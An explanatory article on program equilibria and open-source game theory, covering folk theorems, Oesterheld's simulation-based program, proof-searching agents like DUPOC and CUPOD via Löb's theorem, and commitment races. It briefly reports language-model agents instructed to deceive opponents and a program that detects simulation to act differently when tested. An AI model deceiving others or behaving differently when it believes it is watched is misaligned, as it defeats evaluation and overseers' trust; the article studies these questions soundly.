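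In the Prisoner's Dilemma the security level is 1, which a player can guarantee by defecting. The theorem allows the outcome (2, 2) and also much less equal ones. Suppose the agreed text has the first player always cooperate and the second cooperate half the time. The first player then gets 1 on average and the second gets 2.5. The first player would get no more by departing from the agreed text, so this is also an equilibrium.

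The theorem doesn't predict which of these agreements the players will choose. Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to an estate agent's office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and seller sign the same one. They are unlikely to pick the same contract without talking first, but even non-binding talk makes it fairly likely.

### Why it matters how the players randomise

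Kalai and colleagues point out that Tennenholtz's theorem leaves out some of the best outcomes. In one of their games, each player can fight over a prize or give it up:

| | Other fights | Other gives up |
|---|---|---|
| **Fight** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Give up** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Fighting guarantees each player at least 2. The fair and efficient solution is to toss a coin to decide who gives up, which gives each an expected payoff of 5. But programs that randomise separately can't do this, because sometimes both will fight or both will give up. If each fights with probability *p*, each player's expected payoff is 2*p*² + 10*p*(1 − *p*), which reaches a maximum of only 3.125 when *p* is 5/8.

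The two programs need to act on the same coin toss, and neither player should be able to rig it. Kalai and colleagues use a jointly controlled lottery. Each player secretly picks 1 or 2 at random and writes the number into its program. If the numbers match, the first player fights and the second gives up. If they differ, the roles reverse. A player who picks each number half the time makes the lottery fair, whatever the other player does. If a player submits a program that doesn't take part, the other program fights and holds that player to a payoff of 2.

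Kalai and colleagues prove a complete folk theorem for two players by letting each player pick a number from a continuous range. The theorem covers every payoff pair that a shared lottery over outcomes can produce, provided each player gets at least its security level.

The lottery works only if the players choose their numbers without seeing each other's. An agent that reads the other's new program before it writes its own can pick the number that wins. Kalai and colleagues suggest a cryptographic fix in which each player publishes a large number that is the product of either two or three primes. Nobody else can feasibly tell which, but the player can later prove it by revealing the primes. The program would also have to treat a refusal to reveal them as a loss, since otherwise the loser could withhold them.

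Agents that read each other's entire source code should, by contrast, draw their punishments at random while their programs are running. In a variant of the game, one player can fight in style A or style B, and the other does better by fighting in the same style. The first player can keep the second's payoff low only by being unpredictable. If it picks a style at random before submitting its program, the program contains the choice, and an opponent that reads the whole text can match it. Kalai and colleagues prevent this by limiting what their devices can react to, but agents that read entire programs lack that protection.

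### Merging instead of reading

In 2009, Dai conjectured that two agents able to merge securely into one jointly built machine can make exactly the agreements they could make by reading each other's source code. Other LessWrong members then sketched a proof that compares the program game with a merging game.

In the merging game, each player submits a joint plan, which specifies a move for each player, and a fallback move for itself. If the two plans are the same, the joint machine carries out that plan. Otherwise it plays both fallbacks.

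Any equilibrium outcome of the merging game can also be reached with programs. Both players submit the same program, which contains the plan and both fallbacks. It plays its part of the plan against a copy of itself and the fallback against any other program. Conversely, every program equilibrium gives each player at least its security level. Players in the merging game can therefore submit that equilibrium's outcome as their joint plan, with fallbacks that hold the other player to its security level, and neither gains by proposing a different plan.

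The first version of this argument left out shared coin tosses, which programs can produce with a jointly controlled lottery but a fixed joint plan can't. The participants corrected the argument by letting the plan include a lottery. The joint machine can toss the coin itself, so it doesn't need secret numbers or simultaneous submissions.

One participant objected that an agreement results from bargaining, so it makes little sense to assume the agreement and leave out the bargaining. Dai answered that he was trying to eliminate courts, not bargaining. The program game also eliminates courts but still requires bargaining, since two agents that insist on different divisions submit different texts and end up punishing each other.

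### One added space

The exact-copy program is fragile. If one player adds a space that doesn't change what its program does, the two programs no longer match, and both players get 1 instead of 2. Two agents that implemented the same idea independently would almost certainly choose different variable names or programming languages, so their programs wouldn't match either.

A more tolerant program could ignore differences in spacing, comments and variable names. But Rice's theorem implies that no program can always determine whether another program behaves the same way it does.

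Before a 2013 tournament on LessWrong, one contestant proposed that programs cooperate with each other if they began with the same 117 characters. The rest of each program would determine how it played against everyone else. Another participant replied that the rest of the text might undo the opening, for example by redefining "true" as "false", so two programs with the same opening could still behave differently.

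### Simulating the other program

A program could respond to how another program behaves by running it and copying its move. But two programs that do this to each other never finish, because the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, fixes this with a small change:

```
with probability e:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    run the other program against this one and copy its move
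```

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses the name ε-grounded Fair Bot for a program that cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise simulates the other player and copies its move. When the program plays against itself, the chain of simulations eventually ends at a level that cooperates outright. Every level above copies that move, so both players cooperate with certainty.

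Let *T* be the expected number of rounds in the chain, counting the real run as the first. There is always one round, and with probability 1 − *e* the program starts a simulation that faces the same situation again. So *T* = 1 + (1 − *e*)*T*, which gives *T* = 1/*e*. If *e* is 1 percent, the average is 100 rounds, and fewer than one chain in a hundred lasts more than 500.

To check that two such programs form an equilibrium, suppose one player switches to a program that cooperates with probability *p* when it faces Oesterheld's. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability *e* + (1 − *e*)*p*. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, a player gets 1, plus 2 if the other cooperates, minus 1 if it cooperates itself. The player who switched therefore expects

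1 + 2(*e* + (1 − *e*)*p*) − *p* = 1 + 2*e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*.

If *e* is below 1/2, this payoff grows with *p*, so the player does best by always cooperating, which earns the 2 it already had. If *e* is 1/2, every program earns 2. If *e* is above 1/2, always defecting earns more than 2, because the program cooperates outright too often. So the pair is an equilibrium when *e* is at most 1/2.

A small *e* also limits what the program loses to a defector. Against a program that always defects, it gets 1 − *e* on average, while defecting would get it 1. Cutting *e* from 1 percent to 0.1 percent makes this loss ten times smaller and the average chain ten times longer. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* mentions long running times as a weakness of the program.

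Two agents can cooperate even if they write Oesterheld's program differently or use different values of *e*. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that the program can also be used against programs that are hard to interpret. These could include neural networks, since an agent can run one without knowing what its weights mean.

But the other program must not be able to tell a simulation from the real game, or it could act like the borrower that repays only in trials. The rules of a program game give it the same input in both cases, but on a real machine it might detect the simulation by checking the clock or memory.

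Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Each level of simulation corresponds to one round, and the innermost level is the first. He uses this correspondence to turn other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs for a single game. Each level has access only to the level directly below it, so the method doesn't work for strategies that depend on more than the previous round.

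It also fails with three players. Cooper and colleagues explain that a program which simulates both of the others with probability 1 − *e* starts 2 − 2*e* simulations on average. For any *e* below 1/2, this is more than one, so the number of simulations tends to grow at every level. If all the programs can read the same source of random numbers, they can all stop at the same level. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for programs that simulate each other and share such a source. They also show that, without a shared source, these programs can't reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's can.

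### A tournament with visible source code

In the 2013 LessWrong tournament, each contestant submitted one function in the programming language Scheme. The function received an opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return "cooperate" or "defect". Every program played every other program once, and the highest total won half a bitcoin. *Prisoner’s dilemma tournament results* lists 21 entries, and the top three ignored the opponent's code and moved at random. One reader then ran the whole tournament another 100 times:

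| Entry | What it did | Score | Average of 100 re-runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | Defected at random 80 percent of the time | 39 | 35.0 |
| rpglover64 | Chose evenly at random | 38 | 32.0 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Chose evenly at random | 36 | 32.5 |
| selbram | Simulated and copied, after a check on the opponent | 34 | 36.2 |
| Quinn | Defected, except against unconditional cooperators | 33 | 37.1 |
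| Three entries | Always cooperated | 24, 26 and 28 | 26.1 each |

The three programs that always cooperated got different scores, which shows that luck had a large effect on the original ranking. In the re-runs, random play no longer won, but the best entry hardly ever cooperated. Quinn's program also waited nine seconds before defecting, so that an opponent that simulated it twice would run out of time and lose a point.

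The program in second place was meant to cooperate. Its author had expected it to face many programs that simulated and copied their opponents. In the original tournament, none of its opponents passed its check, so it defected every time.

This is weak evidence of how agents with time to prepare would do. The rules forbade contestants to copy each other's code, which made an exact-copy program useless. Many contestants didn't know Scheme, and at least one elaborate entry had a bug that made it fail when it simulated other programs. Contestants also complained that a prize for the highest score gave players a reason to hurt each other, whereas a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma cares only about its own payoff. But the tournament shows that a conditional promise is worth little when few others make a compatible one.

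### Language models that write and read programs

Language models can now write programs for such games and read those of their opponents. To test how well models read programs, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88.0 percent of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84.2 percent of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models did worse on strategies that use randomness.

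Accuracy of this kind could support cooperation if the errors were accidental. Suppose each player cooperates only if it judges the other's program to be a conditional cooperator, and each judgement is right with probability *a*. Against a conditional cooperator, the expected payoff is 1 + *a* for another conditional cooperator and 3 − 2*a* for a defector. Conditional cooperation therefore does better if *a* is above 2/3. At 88 percent accuracy, the expected payoffs are 1.88 and 1.24. But the library wasn't written to fool anyone, whereas a player with something to gain could test many programs and submit one that the other player misjudges.

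Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi-K2 play against each other. Each agent wrote a program, the two programs played ten rounds of a game, and the agents read each other's code and wrote new programs. They did this ten times in each run, with ten runs for each pairing. Some agents were told only to maximise their own score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and some to use deception where it helped.

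The deceptive agents did not clearly outperform their opponents in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma or in a second game, where players collect coins on a grid. The programs examined the opponent's code most in the first round of writing and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on simple variants of tit for tat, which respond to the opponent's past moves. The agents themselves still responded to each other's code. From the second round of writing on, a language model classified only 9.9 percent of the programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous program.

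Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which kind of agent would spread if successful kinds became more common. In the coin game, agents that simply maximised their score took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of only honest cooperators and a population of only deceivers were both stable.

These experiments are weak evidence about commitment. The programs played ten rounds against each other, so they could reward cooperation without reading any code, as tit for tat does. The agents could also replace their programs after every game, so no promise bound them for longer than one game. A closer test would have the programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma once.

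In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had o4-mini read an opponent's program and write the best reply to it. The model revised its reply using error messages and scores from trial games, and then the other side did the same. In three small games where both players always receive the same payoff, the pair found the best outcome almost at once. In a harder task, where two agents must meet on a grid to collect food, the results varied widely and got worse in the later stages.

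Nobody in these games is tempted to cheat, so the players can safely show each other their code. The model that writes each program reads the opponent's code, but the program itself doesn't. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this procedure could easily get stuck in mutual defection. If one side's program always defects, the best reply is to defect, and so is the best reply to that. An agent that only looks for the best reply to the current program has no reason to offer a conditional promise first.

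## Promises that depend on a proof about the other agent

An exact-copy program fails as soon as the other program has an extra space in it. A player can avoid this by basing its promise on what the other program will do. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a program that looks for a proof. They call it DUPOC, which is short for "defect unless proof of cooperation":

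```
for every text of up to k characters:
    if it is a valid proof that the other program
    cooperates with this one:
        cooperate and stop
defect
```

The limit *k* guarantees that the search ends, and it also affects whether DUPOC cooperates. If *k* is 10, DUPOC defects even against a program that always cooperates, because no proof fits into ten characters. If *k* is a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, DUPOC has far more room than it needs for a proof about such a simple program, so it cooperates.

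### Why nobody can exploit it

DUPOC cooperates only if it finds a valid proof that the other program will cooperate. If the proof system is sound, the other program will then cooperate, so DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects against it, however large *k* is.

This also means that nobody can earn more than 2 against DUPOC, because a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma gets 3 only by defecting against a cooperator. If two copies of DUPOC cooperate, neither player can gain by switching programs, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

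### Two copies of DUPOC

It is not obvious that two copies do cooperate. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. Such a proof would apparently have to show that the first copy finds a proof that the second copy finds a proof, and so on without end. No finite proof can contain all that, so it seems that both searches must fail and both programs defect.

Most people who hear the question accept this argument. Critch and colleagues put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty across several talks, giving them around five minutes to discuss it in small groups. About 95 percent predicted defection. Critch (2016) reports in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had asked either guessed wrong or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. He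 also guessed wrong at first. These counts are informal, but they suggest that intuition about how such programs behave is unreliable.

Both copies cooperate if *k* is large enough. The regress argument shows only that one way of building the proof never ends, but the proof can be built another way.

#### The proof without length limits

Let T be the proof system that DUPOC uses, and let C be the sentence "DUPOC cooperates with its copy". The only fact we need about DUPOC's code is that if T proves C, then DUPOC finds the proof and cooperates. We can prove this fact in T from the code.

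The proof also uses a sentence that refers to itself. Logicians can construct such sentences in arithmetic by much the same trick that lets a program print its own text. Call this one Ψ:

> If this sentence is provable in T, then C.

The argument has six steps:

1. Suppose that T proves Ψ.
2. Then T also proves that Ψ is provable, because it can check the proof line by line.
3. T now has both "if Ψ is provable, then C" and "Ψ is provable", so it proves C.
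4. If T proves C, DUPOC finds the proof and cooperates, so C is true.
5. Steps 1 to 4 show that if Ψ is provable, then C. This is Ψ itself, so we have proved Ψ.
6. Since we have proved Ψ, it is provable, and by step 5, C is true.

All these steps can be carried out in T, so T contains a proof of C, which both copies are searching for. The argument uses the programs' code only at step 4 and never traces their levels of reasoning about each other.

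The other steps are the standard proof of Löb's theorem, by which T can prove "if S is provable, then S" only when it already proves S. The theorem prevented an agent from approving successors that use its own proof system. Here it helps, because DUPOC's code lets T prove "if C is provable, then C", so a proof of C must exist.

The same argument doesn't prove that DUPOC defects. For that, T would have to establish that if T proves "DUPOC defects", then DUPOC defects. Nothing in DUPOC's code lets T establish this, because DUPOC doesn't search for proofs of its own defection or act on them.

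#### What changes when the search is finite

Löb's theorem shows that a proof of C exists but not that it has fewer than *k* characters. Critch's bounded version handles the length limit. Suppose T can prove, for every *k*, that a statement about *k* is true whenever it has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) characters. Then T proves the statement for every *k* above some threshold, provided *f*(*k*) grows fast enough. For DUPOC, *f*(*k*) is *k*.

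The proof follows the same six steps but keeps track of lengths. The self-referring sentence becomes "if this sentence has a proof of at most *g* characters, then C", where *g* is smaller than *k*. Two things then have to fit:

- In step 3, T combines a proof of Ψ, which takes up to *g* characters, with a proof that this proof exists. The result must have at most *k* characters, or DUPOC won't find it.
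- In step 6, the proof of Ψ must have at most *g* characters.

The condition on step 6 is harder to satisfy because Ψ contains *k* and *g*, so a larger limit might require a longer proof. Critch avoids this problem by proving Ψ once for all large *k*, in a proof with a fixed length of *N* characters. Applying that proof to a particular *k* takes about 2*N* characters plus the digits of *k*, and the number of digits grows very slowly, since a trillion has only about twice as many digits as a million.

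Suppose, for illustration, that *N* is a million and that proving that a proof exists takes ten times as many characters as the proof itself. Let *g* be *k*/20. The combined proof in step 3 then takes *g* + 10*g*, or 55 percent of *k*, plus a few lines. The proof of Ψ takes just over 2 million characters, so *g* must be more than that, and *k* must be more than about 40 million.

Nobody has worked out the threshold for a real proof system, so a player knows from "for large *k*" that a sufficient limit exists, but not which limit to choose. Levine (2026) lists finding the threshold as an open problem in *Math for AI safety*. He adds that someone would first have to show, within a specific system, that one of the lengths in Critch's theorem stays below another, and he refers to a "repaired" form of the cooperation argument.

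The argument with limits on proof length is older than Critch's theorem. *AI cooperation in practice* gives it in twelve steps for a program that cooperates if it can prove that both programs will make the same move. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) credits the result for two copies of the same program, with no limit on proof length, to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev.

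### Programs that look for other proofs

#### Cooperating unless there is proof of defection

Critch and colleagues also describe CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), which searches for a proof that the other program will defect, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. This looks friendlier than DUPOC, because CUPOD cooperates when it can't prove what the other program will do. If the proof system is sound, CUPOD also never defects against a cooperator.

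But for large *k*, two copies of CUPOD defect against each other. The proof is the same as for DUPOC, with "defects" in place of "cooperates". If T proves that CUPOD defects against its copy, then CUPOD finds the proof and defects. By the bounded Löb theorem, such a proof therefore exists.

With a small *k*, CUPOD cooperates with its copy because the proof of defection is too long for its search to find. Two CUPOD agents may therefore cooperate for years, then start defecting once they can search for longer proofs. Critch and colleagues conclude that institutions about to reveal how they work should first switch from policies like CUPOD to policies like DUPOC.

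#### DUPOC against CUPOD

In 2022 Critch and colleagues could only conjecture what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

The proof relies on CUPOD being DUPOC with the two moves swapped. It uses a proof system that treats the names of the moves symmetrically, so swapping the names throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. DUPOC therefore finds a proof that CUPOD cooperates exactly when CUPOD finds a proof that DUPOC defects. If both found their proofs, DUPOC would cooperate and CUPOD would defect, but DUPOC never cooperates with a defector. Both searches must therefore fail, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

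Critch and colleagues had considered a similar argument but saw that it fails if the proof checker treats the two names differently. Duclaux and colleagues avoid this problem with an axiom that the names stand for 0 and 1, without specifying which is which. Their result holds for every *k*, but only in proof systems with this symmetry.

#### Asking for a conditional

A third program, CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the other"), searches for a proof of "if I cooperate, the other program cooperates" and cooperates if it finds one. Since the proof is sound, the other program then cooperates too, so no other program can exploit CIMCIC either.

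CIMCIC's condition for cooperating is weaker than DUPOC's, because any proof that the other program cooperates also proves that it cooperates if CIMCIC does. When CIMCIC plays an exact copy of itself, both halves of this conditional are the same sentence, so the proof takes one line. Critch and colleagues use the bounded Löb theorem to show that CIMCIC also cooperates with DUPOC for large *k*.

Conditionals of this kind can mislead, because in logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Critch and colleagues describe DIMCID, a program meant to protect its owner from exploitation, which defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, the other program defects". Duclaux and colleagues report that DIMCID exploits a harmless opponent by defecting against a program that always cooperates. Critch and colleagues had posed this case as an easy exercise and answered that DIMCID cooperates. Because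 the opponent never defects, the conditional is true if and only if DIMCID defects. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore make it defect, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

#### Which program to install

With large *k*, the player who installs the program on the left gets these payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | Other always cooperates | Other always defects | Other is DUPOC | Other is CUPOD |
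|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DUPOC** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **CUPOD** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **CIMCIC** | 2 | 1 | 2 | Open in 2022 |

If the agents rewrite themselves in turn and the first installs CUPOD, the second has a reason to install DUPOC, which leaves the first with 0. If the first installs DUPOC instead, the second has a reason to cooperate in a way that DUPOC can prove, because cooperation that is too hard to prove earns no reward. DUPOC also rewards programs that reward provable cooperation, so agents that expect to meet it have a reason to install something similar.

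Critch argues that once two DUPOC programs have proved that both will cooperate, neither can defect at the last moment to gain more. If one did, the other would have proved something false, which a sound proof system can't do. As in the loan, the agent made its choice when it installed the program.

### Agents with unlimited search

Two years before Critch's theorem, Barasz and colleagues studied these ideas using agents that search through proofs of any length. One of them, FairBot, is DUPOC without the limit on proof length. No physical machine could run these agents, but they are easier to analyse because nobody has to count the characters in a proof.

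"Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma" objects that FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect and get 3 instead of 2. Defecting may seem unkind, but the paper argues that almost anything can count as an unconditional cooperator if we describe the situation broadly enough. For example, a cold virus "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, but nobody would repay it by infecting friends.

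PrudentBot, an improved agent, cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other program cooperates with it and a proof that the other program defects against a program that always defects. A program that always cooperates fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot cooperates with its own copies and with FairBot, and no other program can exploit it.

The second test needs a stronger proof system than the first. FairBot defects against a defector because its search for a proof of cooperation fails. But Peano arithmetic can't prove that such a search fails, since that would amount to proving its own consistency. For the second test, PrudentBot therefore uses Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that it is consistent.

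FairBot and PrudentBot are both modal agents, which act only on what they can prove about how the other program behaves towards them and towards certain simpler agents. If two programs provably behave alike, a modal agent treats them alike, even if their code differs. Barasz and colleagues show that PrudentBot must refer to a simpler agent. Suppose a modal agent considers only how the other program behaves towards it. If it provably cooperates with FairBot, it must also cooperate with unconditional cooperators, because it can prove that both cooperate with it.

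It is hard to define a best modal agent in a useful way, because for any two that behave differently, some third modal agent cooperates with one and defects against the other. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with unconditional defectors. A player that expected to meet many TrollBots would have to choose a program that does badly against defectors.

#### Do the results carry over to finite searches?

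Barasz and colleagues wrote that all their tools have bounded versions and that their theorems would hold for real programs with suitable limits. Critch's theorem covered simple cases such as FairBot, but in 2022 Critch and colleagues were unsure whether existing logic could provide bounded versions of all the modal agents. They listed a bounded PrudentBot as an open problem.

PrudentBot needs proof that another program's search fails, and Duclaux and colleagues show that such a proof may have to be longer than the search limit. Their argument uses a program that searches for a proof, within *k* characters, that it defects, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. In a sound system it can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be false. So the search fails and the program defects. But if every failed search had a proof of its failure within the same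 *k* characters, the program would have found a proof that it defects.

This affects DUPOC too. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with everyone except CUPOD. It searches for a proof that the other program's text is CUPOD's, and cooperates if it finds none. The search fails against DUPOC, so the program cooperates. But DUPOC will cooperate in return only if it can prove, within *k* characters, that the search fails. Whether such a short proof exists depends on whether a proof system can show in about *n* characters that it has no contradiction of length *n*. That question is unsolved, so nobody knows whether DUPOC cooperates with this program.

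### The cost of searching

As written, DUPOC searches for a proof by the crudest method, which is practical only for very short proofs. Barasz and colleagues said their results don't yet show that intelligent agents will cooperate, partly because the results rely on intractable computations and a perfectly reliable exchange of code.

Critch and colleagues reply that a program doesn't have to try the texts in an arbitrary order, because the bounded Löb theorem holds whatever order DUPOC uses. If the proof that two copies cooperate comes first, both programs find it and cooperate in a fraction of a second. The players can write this proof before they rewrite themselves and include it in their programs, much as the promiser supplies a proof to the lender.

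This solves the problem only for programs that cooperate. The proof in the list relies on DUPOC finding a proof whenever one of at most *k* characters exists, so the full search has to stay in the program as a fallback. Two cooperating copies never run that search, but against a defector DUPOC has to check every text of up to *k* characters before it defects. If the program stopped searching after an hour, its designer would need a new argument to show that it still cooperates with its copy.

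The proofs themselves could also be shorter. The forum post *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb’s Theorem* presents another route to cooperation, based on a lemma by James Payor, and estimates that it is roughly three times as efficient as earlier methods. It works for groups as well as pairs. Let E be the sentence "everyone cooperates". Each agent cooperates if it can prove "if E is provable, then E". The argument is short:

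1. Suppose E is provable. Then "if E is provable, then E" is provable too, because it follows from E.
2. Every agent finds that proof and cooperates, so E is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 prove "if E is provable, then E".
4. Every agent finds this proof and cooperates.

No self-referring sentence is needed, because the agents look for the conditional itself.

### When the other program is hard to read

DUPOC defects against any program that it can't prove will cooperate, even one that would have cooperated. Nobody knows how to prove from a large language model's weights that it will cooperate, so the model would have to hand its move to a small program, as with the account in the loan.

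Programs that use random numbers are less of a problem. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DUPOC that looks for a proof that the other program cooperates with probability at least *q* and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability *q*. For large *k*, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1, which is 90 percent when *q* is 95 percent.

Duclaux and colleagues consider players that see only part of each other's programs. In their model, a program receives a list of programs that the other player may have installed, with a probability for each. Their modified DUPOC cooperates if the programs it can prove cooperative have a large enough total probability. This version can lose to a defector, because the other player's actual program may be one that it could not prove cooperative.

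Partial information about another player's program can be provably worthless. Suppose each player could always replace its program with one that makes a different move but looks the same to the other player. If players don't choose their programs at random, the only stable outcomes are then those of the ordinary game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. A promise based on another agent's code therefore requires at least enough access to that code to detect a program that would break the promise.

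### Do different cooperative programs cooperate with each other?

Two agents that design their programs independently will write different code, use different search limits and perhaps choose different proof systems. Löb's theorem can still be applied despite these differences. Suppose two versions of DUPOC are written in different languages, and let C now mean "both cooperate". A proof of C needs only a few more lines to become a proof that a particular one of them cooperates. So if C has a short enough proof, each program finds a proof that the other cooperates and therefore cooperates itself, and the six steps work as before.

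Critch proves a theorem about any two agents that cooperate whenever they find a proof that the other will, provided that each allows itself a longer search when the other's code is longer. If both search limits are above some threshold, the agents cooperate, even if one limit is much higher than the other.

Barasz and colleagues show that the agents' proof systems can also differ, as long as both include a common part in which the argument works. For example, two versions of FairBot cooperate even if one assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent and the other assumes it is inconsistent.

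Oesterheld found that DUPOC, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and his own program all cooperate with each other, although they are based on quite different ideas. His program usually simulates the other program and copies its move, and otherwise it cooperates outright. If T proves that Oesterheld's program cooperates with DUPOC, then DUPOC finds the proof and cooperates, so Oesterheld's program cooperates whether it copies DUPOC or cooperates outright. By Löb's theorem, T does prove that Oesterheld's program cooperates. Oesterheld mostly ignores limits on proof length, so his results are about unlimited searches.

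PrudentBot needs a small adjustment to cooperate with the simulating program, because the simulating program sometimes cooperates even with a defector. If the simulating program does this 1 percent of the time, PrudentBot must accept programs that defect against defectors only 99 percent of the time. If PrudentBot requires 99.5 percent, it defects. The exact-copy program cooperates with none of the other four.

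### What has been settled since 2022

Critch and colleagues left ten problems open. One of them, the outcome of DUPOC against CUPOD, is now settled for the proof system that Duclaux and colleagues use. They report that Löb's theorem resolves several others. They wrote their results in Lean, so a proof checker has verified every one. AI agents based on Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines in about two months.

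Simulations by Duclaux and colleagues also give some evidence on whether DUPOC would spread through a population, though the general conditions the problem asks for are not yet known. They simulated populations of eight kinds of program, in which programs with higher payoffs became more common. Every population they tried ended in full cooperation. This result assumes one answer to the unsolved question about proof lengths, which affects the outcome of two pairings. When they assumed the opposite answer, 95.9 percent of populations still ended in full cooperation.

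Another of the ten problems is whether Löb's theorem has a more intuitive proof, one that refers to itself as a whole instead of to a specially built sentence. The forum post *Open technical problem* also requests such a proof, to help people understand the theorem.

Critch and colleagues also conjectured that two DUPOC programs with a well-guided search could run on an ordinary computer and cooperate. Nobody seems to have shown this yet. Barasz and colleagues wrote software that calculates what modal agents do from their logical descriptions, without running their searches. Duclaux and colleagues likewise proved the outcomes because running the searches was impractical. As a modest first experiment, Levine suggests running a bounded search in a weak proof system for two specific agents and recording the smallest *k* at which they cooperate.

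## How binding promises go wrong

Two agents can have correct, proved and verified code and still do badly, because each has bound itself to something that doesn't fit with what the other has done. The standard example is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can yield or insist:

| | Other yields | Other insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Insist** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

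Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best reply to an opponent who won't give way is to give way. An agent can therefore expect a payoff of 4 if it visibly installs a program that always insists.

### The race to bind first

If neither agent can bind itself, Chicken has an equilibrium in which each insists half the time. Each then gets 2 on average, and they crash in a quarter of the games.

If both agents can rewrite themselves, then with probability *r* both install the insisting program before either has seen the other's new code, and they crash. Otherwise, each is equally likely to be first. The first gets 4, and the second sees the new code, yields and gets 1. Each agent's average payoff is 2.5(1 − *r*), which is more than 2 only if *r* is below 0.2.

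An agent can't avoid the problem by being the only one to stay out of the race. If the other agent races, staying out earns 1, and racing earns more whenever *r* is below 0.6. If the other agent stays out, racing earns 4 instead of 2. So when *r* is between 0.2 and 0.6, each agent does better by racing whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if neither could rewrite itself.

Racing also tends to raise *r*. Suppose each agent binds itself at a random moment within ten days and needs one day to find out what the other has installed. The chance that they bind within a day of each other is 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent. If racing makes both bind within the first two days, the chance rises to 75 percent and each expects a payoff of only about 0.6. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes a case with such a delay, in which two AI systems each lock a successor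 into demanding 60 percent of some resource before either can verify what the other has done.

#### Bullies and cowards

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that this danger is general. He considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how their present options came about. Such agents threaten others when they expect to benefit, and they give in to credible threats. Each therefore wants to commit before it learns of anyone else's commitments. It can do this even after another agent has committed. If it binds itself on Tuesday without knowing what the other did on Monday, Monday's commitment has not influenced it.

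Such agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each gains by committing early. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems both resolve to punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both solutions are respectable formulas for a fair division, but when the systems meet years later, they end up at war.

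Formulas for a fair split can disagree. Suppose two agents divide 100 units, and the second can use only 50 of them. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives each agent 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get, so the first gets about 67 and the second about 33. If the first agent is bound to demand 67 and the second is bound to fight anyone who demands more than 50, they will fight even though both meant to be fair.

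Kokotajlo presents all this tentatively and isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

#### Can conditional promises stop the race?

Suppose an agent installs a program that yields to any program that yields to it and insists against all others. An opponent that reads this program gets 3 by yielding and 0 by insisting. If both agents install compatible programs of this kind, both get 3, which is more than the race offers at any value of *r*. But an agent that is sure it will be first would still rather install a program that always insists, because it gets 4 if the other yields.

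An agent could also promise to insist *unless* the other has already bound itself to insist. DiGiovanni explains that an agent may not want this exception, because an opponent that sees it can make a high demand, knowing the agent will back down. The exception should cover only commitments that the other agent made without knowing about it, but that agent's code doesn't show what it knew when it installed the code.

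A waiting period would help more. Both agents announce their new programs, but neither program takes effect for a week, after which each agent may confirm or withdraw its program based on what the other announced. Two agents that both plan to insist would find this out before they crash. They would still have to settle which one withdraws, so the waiting period would only postpone part of the race to commit first.

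#### Giving way only some of the time

An agent can also respond to early commitments in a way that makes them unprofitable. Suppose two agents are dividing $10, and the first considers $5 each fair. If the second has committed to demanding $6, the first accepts with a probability just below 5/6. The second agent then earns slightly less than $5 on average, so it gains nothing over asking for $5.

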